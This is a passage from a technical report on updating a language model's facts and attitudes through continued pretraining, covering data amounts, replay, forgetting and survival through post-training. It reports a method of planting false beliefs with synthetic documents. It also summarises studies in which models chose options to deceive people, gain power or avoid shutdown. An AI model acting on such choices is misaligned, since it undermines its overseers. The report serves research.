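Gekhman's earlier work suggested a different cause, that the model learns a habit of answering without any basis. Both types of invented name should encourage that habit equally, so the gap between them is evidence against it being the main cause. However, the invented facts were all of one type, and in the earlier experiment the damage also spread to question types absent from the training set, so both causes may contribute.

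News is more like Bergadena than the random strings, since most of it concerns people, countries and companies the model has already read a lot about. Teaching a model that one government has changed its law could disturb its answers about similar governments, so a test of new knowledge should also include questions about subjects similar to those in the new text.

Kaplan and colleagues limited the damage to about 2 points by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model's predictions moved away from those of a frozen copy. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. The same penalty would hold back a change in attitudes, though. Suppose a share s of the sentences in the corpus approve of weekend flights and the frozen copy gives approval a probability of q₀. If the penalty has the same weight as the ordinary loss, then in the simplest version training settles at

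q = (s + q₀) / 2

If 52% of the public holds a view and the original model gives it 61%, the penalty stops the model at 56.5%, halfway to the target. The model can still learn a new fact, because the fact only has to become the most likely answer, but a value refresh has to match the proportion itself. The penalty therefore suits documents about events better than opinion columns.

### The dose for one new claim

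*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the best estimate of how much text it takes to teach a model one new claim. The researchers chose 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. For each one, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, including news articles and textbook pages, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B by next-token prediction on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then counted how often the model's answers agreed with the claim.

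Agreement usually emerged with 2,000 to 10,000 documents per claim, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. The researchers then kept the amount of training fixed and varied the number of different documents. For the more plausible claims, a much smaller set repeated many times worked about as well as the full set. For one of the least plausible claims, using 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 cut agreement from 80% to 50%.

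New events and norms contradict little in a model's old training text, so the drop from 80% to 50% probably overstates how much repetition would hurt a refresh. Slocum and colleagues included claims about events after the model's cutoff, but these are limited evidence because most of them denied that some surprising event had happened, and the original model already tended to assume that it hadn't. Teaching a model that a surprising event did happen is probably harder.

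They did not test norms, and they list beliefs about right and wrong among the limits of their work. A norm could take fewer documents to teach than a fact. A model that has learned what chatbots do might treat an essay written by a chatbot like one bought from another student, and so form a view with little help from the new text. But that view may differ from the one the public reached, and correcting it would take more documents.

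If a norm gets 25 documents of 1,000 tokens each, as flying did in the 5-million-token example, that is 40 to 200 times less text than Slocum and colleagues used per claim. The real shortfall is larger, because their documents supported one claim throughout, while a news article may cover a new norm in a single paragraph. At the amounts they used, all 5 million tokens together could teach between one and five new claims.

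A model can also do well on direct questions while having learned little. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of up to 80% on questions resembling the training data, but the same fine-tuned model retrieved nothing about new subjects with uncommon names and failed every question that required reasoning.

Training too heavily on new material can make a model bring it up where it is irrelevant. Slocum and colleagues added the web pages, and a marker at the start of each written document, because without them the model brought up the claim in answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a similar finding, that newly learned answers became more probable in irrelevant contexts. A refreshed model might mention chatbots when asked about gardening, and testing it on a set of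 unrelated questions would show whether it does.

### Why varied wording matters

Each repetition of a document teaches a model less, because the gradient from each word shrinks as the model learns to predict it. A model that predicts a sentence about chatbots and homework almost perfectly may still do badly when someone raises the subject in other words, because it has learned the sentence rather than the norm. Training on ten differently worded accounts makes this less likely, since the norm is what they have in common.

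One example of such narrow learning is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" struggles to answer questions that start from B. Models also fail to connect facts from separate documents. If one article reports that universities now require students to declare chatbot use, and another that teachers mark essays more harshly when students do so, a model can learn both facts without connecting them. An essay that discusses the two together states the connection.

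Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different writing instructions were used to produce them. Variety made little difference when they asked the model directly about the claim in the documents, but it greatly improved performance on tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. By analogy, a model that learned a norm from near-identical reports might state it correctly when asked and still ignore it when advising a student. Training on those reports would then improve the model's estimates of public opinion without changing the values it expresses.

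### Rewriting a small corpus into a large one

When a corpus has too little variety, the usual solution is to have a language model write more varied text. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. They had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text, then write a new passage about how each pair or group of three was related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 for each original one.

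They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the new passages, with some replay, and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the articles without showing it the articles. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Over the range they tested, each doubling of the new text added roughly the same number of points. The original model scored 60.4% when it could look up the articles during the test, so training captured about four-fifths of the gain from looking things up.

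Two simpler approaches did worse. Training on the original 1.3 million tokens left the model below its starting accuracy, even though the researchers tuned the number of passes and the amount of replay. They suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set may have harmed the model's general English. Training on 38 million tokens of plain paraphrases helped less than training on the passages about relationships, and the benefit of adding more paraphrases fell off quickly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates these results and attributes the weaker gains from paraphrases to their lack of diversity.

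The failure of training on the original text is the most worrying result for a refresh, because the proposal is to train on a small human-written corpus several times. But the questions tested detailed knowledge of particular articles. A corpus that fails to teach such details can still shift the balance between opinions the model already knows, as Reddit posts and partisan news did in the earlier experiments.

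### Whose opinions survive the rewriting

Rewriting solves the shortage, but the added text lacks the property developers paid to verify, which is that people wrote it. In Yang and colleagues' enlarged corpus, fewer than 3 tokens in 1,000 would be human-written even if the originals were kept. The facts come from people, but a language model chooses the wording and emphasis and writes the commentary that connects the facts.

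Rewriting may be acceptable for reports of events. Developers can check a rewritten passage against its source, and Slocum and colleagues found that clear, consistent documents mattered much more than realistic ones. Rewriting opinions is riskier because the rewriting model has its own biases. It might turn a column that calls weekend flights indefensible into a balanced discussion. A model trained mostly on text from when schools were banning chatbots might add a warning about cheating to a report about schools that accept declared chatbot use. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's comparison of three models suggests that the choice of rewriting model also matters.

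A rewriting model that substitutes its own opinions for those in the original documents has the same effect as contamination by machine-written pages. If it shares the original model's opinions and inserts them in a fifth of the rewritten documents, the refresh closes only four fifths of the gap between the original model's position and the public's, and more rewriting will not help. Developers can measure the substitution by using one classifier to label the position of each original and its rewritten versions. They can also check that the rewritten corpus moves a model's answers closer to the public's than the machine-text control does.

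A reasonable compromise is to have a language model rewrite reports of events and to leave opinion pieces untouched. The model being trained would then learn what happened from machine text and how people reacted from human text. Developers should label the rewritten part as machine-written, link each rewritten passage to its source, and report the size of that part separately. Calling the whole corpus human-written because people wrote the originals would be misleading.

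### Getting variety from people

Several independent accounts of one event provide some of the variety that a rewriting model would. A new law on chatbots in schools might produce news reports, a parliamentary debate, letters from parents and an hour of phone-in radio. These accounts also preserve disagreement, which rewriting tends to reduce. If each of the 1,528 American newspapers in Russell and colleagues' collection wrote its own article about a major event, the total would approach the 2,000 documents at the lower end of Slocum and colleagues' range. But newspapers often reprint the same agency report, and near-copies add little. Only the largest stories would have enough separate accounts, and a norm that spreads with little publicity would have few.

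Interviews can fill these gaps. Ten-minute interviews with 500 people on one subject would produce about a million tokens. Paying the speakers would cost roughly $1,700, and interviewers and transcription would be extra. If developers chose speakers the way pollsters do, the speakers' views would be closer to the public's than columnists' views are. The text would still be unusual in that everyone would be answering the same questions.

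The closest test of repeated training passes over ordinary documents had less encouraging results. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) chose 100 people and places and collected the latest Wikipedia article on each, plus up to 99 of the other articles that mentioned it most often. They trained three models on the resulting 9,171 articles using several variants of LoRA, and asked ten questions about each subject after every pass. The loss fell steadily, but the models repeatedly learned subjects and then lost them. Llama 3.1 8B met the researchers' standard on 36 subjects before training and on at most 43 afterwards. It met the standard on 73 when the researchers put the right article in the prompt.

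Mousavi and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B for 100 passes on only the 100 main articles. Its factual answers were best after three to five passes and then became much worse. Answers about subjects that were common in the original training text improved briefly, while answers about rare subjects hardly improved.

This is only a weak test of using several accounts, because an article that mentions a politician may not repeat the latest news about her. The models were also small, and LoRA may limit how much they can learn. Still, repetition failed for Mousavi and colleagues, whereas it worked for Slocum and colleagues with a reduced set of documents. The most likely reason is that Slocum and colleagues had many documents about one claim, while Mousavi and colleagues had one main article per subject. Extra passes seem able to replace some variety in the documents when there is plenty, but not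 when there is almost none.

Retrieval works better than training for events. Developers could let a model look up recent reports when it needs them and reserve training for attitudes, for which retrieval works badly. Combining the two also helped in Yang and colleagues' experiment. When both models could look up the articles, the trained model reached 62.6%, against 60.4% for the original.

Developers who train for several passes can't use the loss to decide when to stop. They need to save a copy of the model after each pass and test each one on questions about both the new subjects and older ones. They should use different questions to choose the best copy than to judge the refresh, because picking the highest of ten noisy scores makes any method look better than it is.

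## Training on the new text without losing what the model already knew

Training on new text can damage a model's unrelated abilities, so developers have to test a refreshed model on older subjects. Researchers have a fairly settled method for limiting the damage, which combines a carefully chosen learning rate with some replay (mixing old training text in with the new). But they developed this method on corpora far larger than a typical fresh corpus, and replay has a drawback for a value refresh because the old text contains old attitudes.

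### Why new text damages old abilities

A language model uses the same weights to predict a recipe, a proof and an opinion column, so an update that makes a recent column more likely also slightly changes its predictions for the other two. If the training text contains only columns, the loss doesn't measure errors on recipes or proofs. Training can then keep lowering the loss while the model gets much worse at predicting them, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

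Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, derive an approximation for the damage. After long pretraining, the weights are close to the point where the loss on the old text is lowest, so a small move in any direction hardly changes it. If d is the distance the weights have moved and c is how sharply the loss curves upwards in that direction, then

rise in loss on old text ≈ ½ × c × d²

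Moving the weights twice as far from their starting point roughly quadruples the increase in loss on old text, for example from 0.02 to 0.08. This approximation fails for large moves, but it suggests that a short, gentle run should do little harm. It also explains why replayed old text has almost no effect on the weights at first, when its loss is already near the minimum. As the weights move away, its gradient pulls them back in proportion to the distance.

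A value refresh needs some of this forgetting, because the model learned its outdated attitudes from old text too.

### Raising the learning rate again and replaying old text

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. In pretraining, developers usually raise it from zero to a peak over a short warm-up, then lower it gradually to about a tenth of the peak. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, studied how to continue pretraining a model that has finished this schedule. They pretrained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed English collection from 2020. They then continued training it on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection, or on 200 billion tokens of German web pages.

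Warming up and decaying the learning rate a second time taught the model more of the new text than leaving the rate at its low final value or holding it at the peak. A higher peak led to more learning and more forgetting. Varying the warm-up from 0 to 2% of the run made no lasting difference, although the loss jumped briefly when there was no warm-up.

The second schedule alone caused a lot of forgetting, so they also tested replay. Replayed tokens replaced new ones, so the amount of training was the same in every run. The table gives the final losses, where lower is better. Before the second round of training, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17.

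| Replay share | English update: loss on old text | English update: loss on new text | German update: loss on old text | German update: loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retrained from scratch on both | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Even 1% replay removed about two-thirds of the forgetting in the English update and half of it in the German one, and the model learned the new text almost as well. Larger models also forget slightly less. Without replay, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.23 in a 10-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.27 in the small model.

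Ibrahim and colleagues intended the 1% figure for new datasets of at least 100 billion tokens, and in their English run it came to 3 billion tokens of old text. For a fresh corpus of 100 million tokens, 1% would be a million tokens, or about a thousand documents, which is too few to represent everything a model has learned. A refresh also moves the weights much less than a 300-billion-token run does, so the right share has to be found through experiments on smaller corpora.

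### Updating a model month by month

Switching from one dataset to another only loosely resembles the passing of time. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) divided English pages from Common Crawl into 114 monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on each later collection in turn. The largest runs used 440 billion tokens in total, with about 2.9 billion in each monthly update.

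The experiments compared three ways to limit forgetting. Some runs changed only the learning rate, for example by lowering its peak from one month to the next. Others replayed text from earlier months, either giving it half of each update or giving every month so far an equal share. The rest added a penalty to the loss. The LwF penalty discourages predictions that differ from those of the previous month's model, and the EWC penalty discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier months.

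For comparison, Li and colleagues also retrained a model from scratch about every two years. The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as the continual run. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the table shows the difference in loss from the last retrained model, which had trained on text from all 114 months, so positive numbers are worse.

| Method | Months before the update | Month of the update | Later months |
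|---|---|---|---|
| New text only, same peak rate each month | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New text only, falling peak rate | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| LwF penalty | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC penalty | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Replay, equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Replay, half of each update | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, half of each update, falling peak rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
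| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Only replay, which mixes older text into each update, brought forgetting close to zero. Giving every month an equal share of the update worked slightly better on old text than giving replay half. But by the end, the equal split left only one token in 114 for new text, and the model fell behind on current text. With half replay and a peak learning rate that fell over time, the model nearly matched the retrained models on old months and beat them on current ones, because a retrained model was up to two years out of date.

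The near-parity depends on how Li and colleagues counted tokens. The continual model trained on 440 billion tokens, while the last retrained model trained on 220 billion. When the continual model also had 220 billion, the same method was 0.025 worse on old months. The retrained model also averaged slightly higher on 22 standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, at 50.6% against 49.3%. For an organisation that has to keep a model current for years, total cost matters most and continual training is the better choice, but these results don't show that it is as good as retraining for the same number of tokens per model.

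Li and colleagues also scored the models on text from particular fields. This table uses the same measure, for text from about the time of each update:

| Text | No replay | Replay, half of each update | Replay, equal share for every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| PyTorch manuals (software released in 2016) | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
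| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| NumPy manuals (software dating from 1995) | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| News sites | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

Replay hurt in fields that change quickly and helped in stable ones. Public opinion seems to include both kinds, since only about a fifth of the survey pairs that Saha and colleagues studied had shifted strongly. Replay would therefore probably protect a model's answers on most questions but make it harder to update the few that a refresh is meant to change. The loss on news articles could miss this problem, because it averages over every word and few of those words express a changed attitude. Giving half of each update to old text did not worsen that loss, but the model may still have learned less about changed attitudes.

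### Replay with much smaller corpora

A fresh corpus of 100 million tokens is about one-thirtieth the size of one of those monthly updates. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text, then trained them on just 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, mixed with varying amounts of replayed web text. They evaluated the models only on the new kind of text, where replay might seem to have no benefit.

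In all three fields, the best mixture beat training on the new text alone. To do as well without replay, a model would have needed 1.09 times as much code or 1.87 times as many instructions. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay reduces the jump in loss during the first few updates on unfamiliar text, or gives the model more time to recover from it, and that it also makes the model less likely to fit the quirks of a small sample. The benefit disappeared when three-quarters of the new text had already appeared in pretraining.

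In their experiment closest to a refresh, Kotha and Liang continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque. Meta hasn't released Llama's training data, so they replayed a public web collection instead, and accuracy on a Basque reasoning test rose by up to 2%. These results make replay more attractive for small corpora, but they measure skill and prediction, not expressed values.

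Replay also affects which learning rate to use. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models, with 6 million parameters, on English and then on Spanish until both reached the same loss. A low learning rate on Spanish reduced forgetting, while replay allowed a high rate without the usual forgetting, which shortened the run. Below a certain point, lowering the rate did not reduce forgetting further and took proportionally more updates.

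Developers can let the share of replayed old text change during training instead of fixing it in advance. Thede and colleagues score old and new passages and fill each update with the highest-scoring ones. A new passage's score is the model's current loss minus the loss of a specialist copy trained only on the new text, which shows how much the model still has to learn. An old passage's score is the current loss minus the original model's loss, which shows how much the model has forgotten. For example, a new passage with a current loss of 2.4 and a specialist loss of 2.1 scores 0.30, while an old passage with a current loss of 2.05 and an original loss of 2.00 scores 0.05, so the new passage is trained on first. Replay therefore starts at zero and grows as the model forgets, reaching 19–32% of each update by the end.

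In one test on legal text with a 12-billion-parameter model, this competitive method cut forgetting by 43% compared with a fixed 10% replay share, and the model learned the new text just as well. But a well-chosen fixed share can be about as effective. When a 9-billion-parameter model trained on German, its loss on general text rose by 0.028 with the competitive method, 0.019 with a fixed 32% share, and 0.419 with no replay. *When to Review* (2026) similarly schedules each passage for review, as in human spaced repetition, because uniform replay uses training time on text the model already remembers well.

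### Replay rehearses the attitudes a refresh is meant to change

Replay text brings back the mix of opinions that produced the model's current answers. The weekend-flights example shows how much this can cost. The original model approves 61% of the time and the public 52%. Suppose that the fresh corpus has 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens, that one document in 200 takes a position on flying, and that the replay text takes positions equally often but approves 61% of the time. Training then settles at the average of all the documents about flying:

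| Old to new | Old tokens per pass | Total tokens per pass | Documents about flying (new + old) | Approval where training settles | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0 | 100 million | 500 + 0 | 52% | 100% |
| 1:1 | 100 million | 200 million | 500 + 500 | 56.5% | 50% |
| 9:1 | 900 million | 1 billion | 500 + 4,500 | 60.1% | 10% |

A 9:1 mixture costs five times as much training as a 1:1 mixture and closes a fifth as much of the gap.

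Replay weakens the effect of the fresh documents less in a run that stops before the model settles. By the earlier formula, n documents push the model by n × (s − q), so the 500 fresh documents start with a push of 500 × (0.52 − 0.61) = −45, and the replay text starts with none. When the model reaches 58%, the fresh documents push by −30, while replay pushes back by +15 at 1:1 and would push back by +135 at 9:1. A short run at 1:1 therefore loses little of its effect to replay, but at 9:1 the model settles after moving less than one percentage point.

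Selecting fresh documents that discuss the disputed subjects reduces the conflict. If the fresh corpus contains opinions on flying five times as often as the replay text, mixing replayed and fresh text 1:1 closes 83% of the gap, and mixing them 9:1 closes 36%. Taking any replayed opinion writing from the last year or two before the model's cutoff also helps. If 56% of the opinions on flying in that writing are favorable, a 1:1 mixture brings approval to 54% and closes 78% of the gap. Mathematics and reference works can still come from any year.

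The competitive method is riskier here than a fixed share. It selects old passages whose loss has risen since training began. If a refresh works, these will include passages that express the attitudes it made rarer, and training on them would push the model back toward those attitudes. Developers could avoid this by excluding opinion pieces on the refreshed subjects from the pool of old passages.

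Penalties for departing from a frozen copy have the same weakness, as the calculation based on Kaplan and colleagues' method showed. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes having the model write its own replay text as a common substitute when the original data are missing. This would train the model directly on its current opinions.

### Replaying only text without opinions

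A more thorough solution is to replay only text that expresses no values, such as code, proofs, manuals and tables of facts. In principle, this would protect the model's skills while allowing its attitudes to change. No published experiment appears to have tried it. Li and colleagues list filtering the replay text as future work, but their aim is to keep the most useful passages from older months. Ibrahim and colleagues also leave the choice of replay text to future work.

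Existing evidence suggests that replaying only code and proofs would protect the wrong things. When Thede and colleagues trained a model on German, it remembered mathematics textbooks well and forgot the most from broad collections of web pages, which are full of opinions. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* also reports less forgetting when the same number of replayed tokens covered a wider range of facts, and code and proofs cover a narrow range.

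Filters will also miss documents. If a filter catches two-thirds of the old documents about flying, a 9:1 mixture still contains 1,500 of them against 500 new ones, and the refresh closes only a quarter of the gap. Filters can also add bias by missing some kinds of documents more often than others. The classifier that Ceron and colleagues used caught fewer left-leaning than right-leaning news articles. A filter with the same flaw would turn an even political mix into one with 41 left-leaning articles for every 25 right-leaning ones, and every replayed batch would push the model left.

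Removing all opinions from the replay data would also leave nothing to hold the model's views steady on questions where the public hasn't changed its mind, so a corpus of newspaper columns could easily pull the model towards columnists' views on those questions. It seems better to remove old opinions only on subjects where surveys show a real shift. Developers could test this with three runs on the same fresh corpus, using ordinary replay, replay without opinions on the shifted subjects, and replay without any opinions. Comparing the runs would show how far the model's answers moved and how much the extra movement weakened its older abilities.

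### Settings for a corpus of 100 million tokens

No study has tuned these settings for a value refresh, so the following are starting points to test. Developers should try them on a small model first, since Thede and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model could be used to choose a good sequence of training text for a model nearly nine times its size.

A 1:1 mixture of old and new text seems the best first choice. Developers should draw different old text on each pass, as Kotha and Liang did, and shuffle it thoroughly with the new. Ibrahim and colleagues had poor results when they trained on one type of source after another.

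The number of updates matters as much as the number of tokens. Kotha and Liang used about 4 million tokens per update, so a 100-million-token corpus would provide only about 24 updates per pass. With 500,000 tokens per update, the 1:1 mixture of 200 million tokens provides 400. A 1% warm-up would then last only four updates. About 20 would be safer, because the loss can jump sharply at the start of a short run.

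The published learning rates disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues used peaks between half and twice the pretraining peak, while Li and colleagues found that a thirtieth of it worked best, probably because their updates were smaller and more frequent. That makes a thirtieth a reasonable place to start, with a hundredth and a tenth as alternatives. After the warm-up, the usual decay is

rate = 0.1P + 0.45P × (1 + cos(π × f))

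where P is the peak and f is the fraction of the decay completed. The rate is P at the start, 0.55P halfway and 0.1P at the end.

This schedule requires developers to choose the length of the run beforehand. A more flexible schedule holds the learning rate constant and lowers it sharply over the last 10% of training, which worked best in Kotha and Liang's experiments on midtraining. Developers can save copies during the constant phase and run a short decay from each one. Those who own the model can also start from a copy saved before its original learning rate decayed, which people who work with downloaded models rarely have. In the same experiments, a given amount of new text was worth 2.8 to 9.9 times as much when training continued on a single schedule as when it restarted after a full decay.

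Published limits on the number of passes don't apply easily to corpora of other sizes. Kotha and Liang's models could train on their 4 million tokens up to 64 times before overfitting, but each pass was only about one update. Thede and colleagues' runs on billions of tokens stopped improving after about two passes. For 100 million tokens, one to five passes is a sensible range.

Ibrahim and colleagues and Li and colleagues trained all of a model's weights. LoRA takes less compute, and developers can remove the added weights if the refresh goes wrong, but it doesn't prevent forgetting. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to teach a small model a series of tasks. Without replay, the model's scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 12.6 to 27.4 points, depending on the benchmark. Storing 2% of the old examples and replaying them at well-chosen times reduced the drop to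 2.9 to 5.0 points. These were classification and instruction tasks with clear answers, and no study has compared LoRA with full training on attitudes. Since LoRA may also limit how much a model learns, it suits pilot runs, with full training as the comparison.

### Which older abilities to test and when to stop

Average loss on old text is a poor test of forgetting on its own. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on one English collection and then on another, and the loss on the first collection kept falling during the second stage. They then gave the model the 32 tokens before the name of a person, place or other item and checked whether it could supply the name. Its ability to supply names that were common in the first collection but rare in the second dropped sharply and recovered slowly. Common words, which are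 easy to predict, dominate the average and hid this forgetting. The models were small and still learning basic English, so the loss on old text is more likely to rise in a mature model, but the average can still hide the forgetting of rarer knowledge.

Replaying text from another source can also hide forgetting. Thede and colleagues didn't have Qwen3.5's original training data, so they replayed another developer's. In the German run, 32% replay cut the rise in loss on the replacement text by 95%, but it reduced the drop in multiple-choice scores only from 10.8 points to 3.9. Part of the reason is that the model can lower its loss by learning the replacement text, without recovering what it used to know. In a value refresh, it may also learn the opinions in that text.

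Tests should therefore cover the four groups that Thede and colleagues used (factual recall, reasoning, common sense and other languages), the names test, and any skill the model's users depend on, such as coding. Developers should keep about 1% of each source, old and new, out of training and measure the loss on it separately. They should also set a limit before training, such as a fall of one point on any group of tests, and stop at the last saved copy that stays within it. If a further pass moves the answers to survey questions no closer to the public than the old-text control does, they should stop even if the model is still well within the limit. They should make the final choice after post-training, which can undo part of the change.

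### Signs that a run has gone wrong

Rising loss on old text is the most familiar warning sign, but its meaning depends on where and when the loss rises. If it rises on old columns about flying and stays level on encyclopaedias, mathematics and other languages, the refresh is probably working. If it rises everywhere, the learning rate is too high or there is too little replay. A jump in the first few updates is normal, and is a concern only if the loss hasn't recovered by the end of the first pass.

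Copied phrases are a sign of too many passes. Developers can give the model the first 32 tokens of a document from the fresh corpus and count how many of the next 32 it reproduces exactly. Running the same test on unused articles from the same publications shows how much overlap comes from ordinary journalistic phrasing. If the rate is much higher for the training documents, the model has memorised them. Another sign is a columnist's favourite expression turning up in answers on unrelated topics. Near-duplicate articles make both problems worse, so developers should remove them before reducing the number of passes.

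A change of stance on a subject the refresh wasn't meant to affect is the hardest failure to notice. A corpus bought to update a model's views on flying and chatbots might also shift its views on taxation, because people who write columns tend to hold certain views on it. Developers can detect this with the survey questions on which public opinion has stayed the same. If the old-text control has shifted in the same direction, the likely cause is the choice of publications, and the developers need a more balanced set of writers. If only the refreshed model has shifted, something in the recent text is responsible. Restoring replay on that subject is then an easy first remedy, since the developers want to keep the old attitudes there.

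## Keeping the change through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

A refresh has to survive post-training, which changes the same weights and uses examples that carry opinions of their own.

### Where to apply the refresh

Developers can refresh the base model and repeat the post-training, train the finished assistant on the fresh corpus, or refresh a copy of the base model and add the resulting weight change to the finished assistant.

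Refreshing the base model keeps the usual order of training stages, so post-training starts from the newer mix of attitudes. This approach requires the original post-training data and settings, which people working with a downloaded model may not have.

Training the finished assistant on raw text requires only the assistant. But next-token training on newspaper columns teaches it to continue columns, which weakens its habit of answering requests. It may also weaken the assistant's safety training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can do this. A short round of instruction tuning afterwards can repair some of the damage.

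The remaining route, called grafting, never trains the assistant on the new text. Developers subtract the original base model's weights from the refreshed base model's weights and add the difference to the assistant:

new assistant = assistant + a × (refreshed base − original base)

where a is normally 1. If a weight is 0.500 in the original base model, 0.503 in the refreshed one and 0.520 in the assistant, the new assistant's weight is 0.523. The method assumes that the effects of the refresh and of post-training simply add up. That is roughly true of small changes and less true of large ones, so developers can lower a if the new assistant behaves oddly.

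| Route | What developers need | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh the base model, then repeat post-training | Base model, post-training data and settings | Post-training undoes the refresh |
| Train the finished assistant on raw text | The assistant | The assistant loses some of its training |
| Add the weight change to the assistant | The assistant and the base model it came from | The two sets of changes interfere |

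Most of the evidence on whether a change lasts comes from the first of these routes, and it conflicts.

### Pretraining text that outlasted post-training

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether a model trained on many stories about badly behaved AI systems will behave badly itself. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model got the ordinary mixture, and another got the same mixture with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got the ordinary mixture plus about 5.5 billion tokens of machine-written documents, roughly 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

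The test had 4,174 questions, each with a safe option and an option that would help the AI deceive people, gain power or avoid being shut down. The documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the unsafe option.

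| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about bad behavior | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about good behavior | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through identical post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the ordinary mixture chose the unsafe option 34% of the time on the questions with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained with added documents about good behavior.

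Another of their models is closer to a refresh, because they trained it on 500 million tokens of the good-behavior documents and 500 million tokens of replay after it had finished its ordinary base training. Its rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. Adding the text at the end gave nearly the same result with an eleventh of the purpose-written tokens.

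The result is encouraging, but a shift in the base model can change direction during post-training. The model trained on documents about bad behavior ended post-training with a lower unsafe rate than the model trained on the ordinary mixture. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behavior made that behavior easier to target in post-training. They trained only one model of each kind, and every document argued for the same side, unlike the documents in a fresh corpus.

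### When 2% of the later examples disagree

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a job in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews. The clerk can choose the cheapest crew or follow a fictional Charter, whose rules favor crews that have had less work and never mention price.

The researchers generated documents describing clerks who followed one of these principles and mixed them 1:1 with replay. They trained models with 12 to 110 billion parameters on up to a billion tokens, gave them ordinary instruction tuning, and then trained them on 8,192 examples of the job. In each example, the crew the Charter called for was also the cheapest, so the examples taught the model how to do the job without showing which principle to follow. In a second version, 164 of the examples (2%) showed the clerk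 choosing the cheapest crew when the Charter called for a different one.

The test used cases in which the principles led to different crews. The table gives the share of decisions in which GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the Charter.

| Midtraining text | After neutral examples | After 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text (control) | 37% | 5% |
| 190 million tokens about the Charter | 90% | 13% |
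| 1 billion tokens about the Charter | 89% | 17% |

With neutral examples, the 190 million tokens raised rule-following by 53 points over the control, compared with 8 points when 2% of the examples conflicted. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens added only 4 more points, and there was no control of that size.

The paper gives the amount of text that did this as 45,000 tokens in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in an appendix. The examples were 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so 164 of them should total between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens. Depending on the figure used, the Charter documents contained roughly 1,000 to 4,000 times as many tokens as the conflicting examples.

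The 164 conflicting examples, though only 2% of the total, were the only ones that bore on the choice between the two principles, and all of them favored the same one. The other 98% were equally consistent with both. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which 10% of the examples favored the Charter and 10% favored the cheapest crew. That also removed most of the effect of midtraining, which suggests that explicit examples outweigh background documents even when the examples disagree with each other.

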